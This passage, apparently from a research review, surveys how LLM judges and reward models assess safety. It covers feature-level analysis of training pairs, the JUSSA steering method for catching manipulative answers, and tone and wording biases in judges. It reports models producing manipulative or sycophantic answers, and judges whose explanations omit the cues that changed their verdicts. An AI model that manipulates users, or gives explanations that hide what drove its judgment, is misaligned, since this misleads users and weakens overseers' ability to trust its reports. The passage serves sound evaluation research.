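These features identify training pairs that affect safety accuracy. When Shi and colleagues flipped the labels on the 5% of pairs that the features marked as most strongly favouring safety, a new 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on safety comparisons fell from 92.3% to 71.8%. Flipping a random 5% had no such effect. The targeted flips didn't lower accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons, so the features seem more specific than a general signal for good and bad. Removing the 4% of pairs that scored lowest raised safety accuracy to 94.2%.

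The evidence that these features track harm is weaker. GPT-4o rated them on a scale where the top score, 5, covered anything strongly related to safety, including unsafe content and refusals, so a feature could score 5 just by responding to a dangerous topic. Some features, such as one for insults, seem to respond to tone, while others respond to subjects such as hacking or personal data.

Several examples suggest that the features often detect talk about harm. One user asked how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The preferred answer gave writing advice and the rejected one refused, yet the features favoured the refusal. The highest-ranked feature was more active in preferred answers, even though GPT-4o described it as capturing content that promotes harm. This would make sense if the feature responds to any mention of harm, because answers that refuse a request often mention what they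 are refusing to do.

But the features respond to more than unpleasant wording. In another example, they strongly favoured the plain refusal over the rejected answer, which began with "Absolutely" and offered someone's full credit card details.

Shi and colleagues also multiplied one feature's activity by five. The rewards for preferred answers rose by 1.04 on average across 20 safety pairs, but by only 0.02 across 20 chat pairs. This shows that the feature can affect the reward in safety conversations. The chat result is less informative, because multiplying an inactive feature leaves it inactive. Researchers would need to run polite dangerous answers and blunt safe ones through the model to tell whether the feature responds to harm or to tone.

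### Giving the judge a more honest answer for comparison

Some unsafe answers mislead the user without containing anything obviously dangerous. *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) introduces JUSSA, a method meant to make such answers easier to detect. JUSSA steers the model that wrote the answer to produce a more honest alternative, and the judge reads the two together.

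The researchers had a small model, Gemma-2-2b, answer questions with and without instructions to manipulate the user. They used a single example to optimise a steering direction that made the model likely to give its honest answer even under the manipulative instructions. They steered the model along this direction to produce the alternative texts. The judge scored both the original and the alternative from 0 to 10 for manipulation, but only the original's score counted.

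In one case, the user asked whether a "growth mindset" is the key to professional success. The manipulative answer cited a study in which 92% of experts supposedly agreed that it is crucial. GPT-4.1 nano, a small judge, scored this answer 2 for manipulation when it was shown alone, and 7 when it was shown with an alternative answer saying that no single factor guarantees success.

Over nine kinds of manipulation, the average AUC for telling manipulative answers from honest ones rose from 0.893 to 0.946 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.859 to 0.929 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of the gain came from pairs that the judge had ranked wrongly on its own. (Some improvement on those pairs was likely anyway, because the researchers had selected them for the judge's mistakes.)

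Showing the judge an alternative answer helped only when the alternative was a good one. On a pooled measure for GPT-4.1, the judge alone had an AUC of 0.846. A steered alternative raised it to 0.911, and asking the model to be honest raised it to 0.876, but showing the judge another ordinary answer lowered it to 0.778.

The method also made detection worse in some cases. For GPT-4.1 nano, the AUC for manipulation fell from 0.813 to 0.730. In a separate test on flattering feedback about poems, GPT-4.1's AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.907. GPT-4.1 was already very good at spotting flattery without the method, so it doesn't mistake pleasant feedback for honest feedback, at least when it is asked about sycophancy.

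Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may partly represent the style of honest answers, such as hedging. In steered answers, the model identified itself as an AI more often, and a judge might have learned what to look for from such phrases. The results also exclude four kinds of manipulation where the "honest" answers were often manipulative too or the manipulation was too subtle to detect. JUSSA therefore improves detection of fairly subtle dishonesty, but the hardest cases remain untested.

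### Why a judge's explanation is weak evidence

A judge's explanation can leave out what changed its verdict, as happened in *Context Over Content* when the prompt mentioned the stakes. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judges compare pairs of answers for quality rather than safety. They gave the answers invented labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels.

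The swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points on factual questions, and how often Claude 3 Haiku chose it by 71 points on creative writing. Neither judge mentioned the dates in its explanations. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with similar labels, also found no mention of the labels.

Some judges' explanations mentioned the dates. The dates appeared in 57% of Qwen3-235B's explanations on factual questions but only 5% on creative writing, and swapping the dates changed its choices on both. Explanations that mention a cue can therefore help an auditor, who still can't assume that a cue had no effect because an explanation omits it.

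Judges can also produce plausible reasons for contradictory verdicts. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a judge read an answer to a request for a phishing email. It said yes when asked whether the answer *provided* usable guidance, explaining that the text tricked people into changing their passwords. It also said yes when asked whether the answer *avoided* giving such guidance, because the text didn't describe how to capture passwords. Either explanation might have convinced someone who read it alone. In steering experiments, question-answering models also sometimes invented facts to support a verdict that the steering had caused.

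### Which checks would catch a tone bias?

Paired tests that change only the tone are the best supported by evidence because they measure the suspected error directly. They also need repeated runs on identical text to measure random variation. Zhou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Chat gave inconsistent verdicts on 4.8% of answers when it read the same text three times, while no added sentence changed more than 3.5% of its correct verdicts. Without the repeated runs, the researchers might have mistaken noise for bias. A developer worried about valence should test warm and cold versions of both safe and harmful answers, because a judge that became stricter about everything would seem to improve if tested only on harmful answers.

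The result may depend on the judge's instructions. Zhang had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers with 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. The measured rate of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Zhang had no correct labels to show which prompt was best, but Zhou and colleagues cut GPT-4o-mini's worst error rate from 19.9% to 1.7% with a short prompt telling it to ignore tone and grade only actionable harmful content. The original prompt had also told it to judge content rather than tone, so such an instruction doesn't always work.

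Asking a judge the same question in both positive and negative form catches a different problem, which is that judges can contradict themselves. Hwang and colleagues tested 14 judges this way. On 300 answers to harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B contradicted itself 41% of the time, GPT-5 11% and Llama 3.3 70B 5%. But a judge that equates pleasant with safe would pass this test, because it would consistently call the cheerful endorsement of smoking safe.

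A formula from *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026), a study of models answering moral dilemmas, makes the difference clear:

P = sigmoid((θ ± m) / s)

Here θ can be read as the model's leaning towards an option, m is the influence of the question's wording, and s controls how decisive the model is. If θ is 1, m is 0.5 and s is 1, the model chooses the option 82% of the time with one wording and 62% with the other. The average is 72%, close to the model's rate of 73% with no wording effect. In a judge, a bias towards pleasant answers would be part of θ, so averaging would not remove it.

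Checking facts separately could expose the false claim that smoking is harmless, whatever its tone, but it would not catch accurate instructions for making a poison. The check also must not depend on the judge's impression of the answer. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2026) found that judges of code remained biased even when prompted to write test cases before scoring. Running those tests would provide independent evidence. For safety, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest replacing "Which answer is safer?" with specific questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, but they didn't test this.

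Judges from different model families help less than their number suggests, because they often make the same mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which didn't test safety, the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of a ten-judge panel at about 3.5 and found that using different model families didn't remove the shared errors.

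A panel of judges works better if its members have opposing biases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose three judges partly for this reason, and their majority vote was more robust than most single judges. It was still sensitive to apologies, which is unsurprising because nine of the 11 judges they tested favoured them. A panel would likewise favour pleasant answers if most of its members did.

Monitoring internal signals is the least proven check for safety. A classifier reading judges' activations has predicted some biased quality scores, but only for cues like those in its training data. Nulling a direction in reward models removed some biases but left most sycophancy in place. Valence readings are untested as a warning sign, but the four kinds of smoking answer could be used to test them on a safety judge. If the reading is high for both pleasant answers and low for both unpleasant ones,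 it measures tone. It would then be useful as a warning only if the judge's mistakes followed the same pattern.
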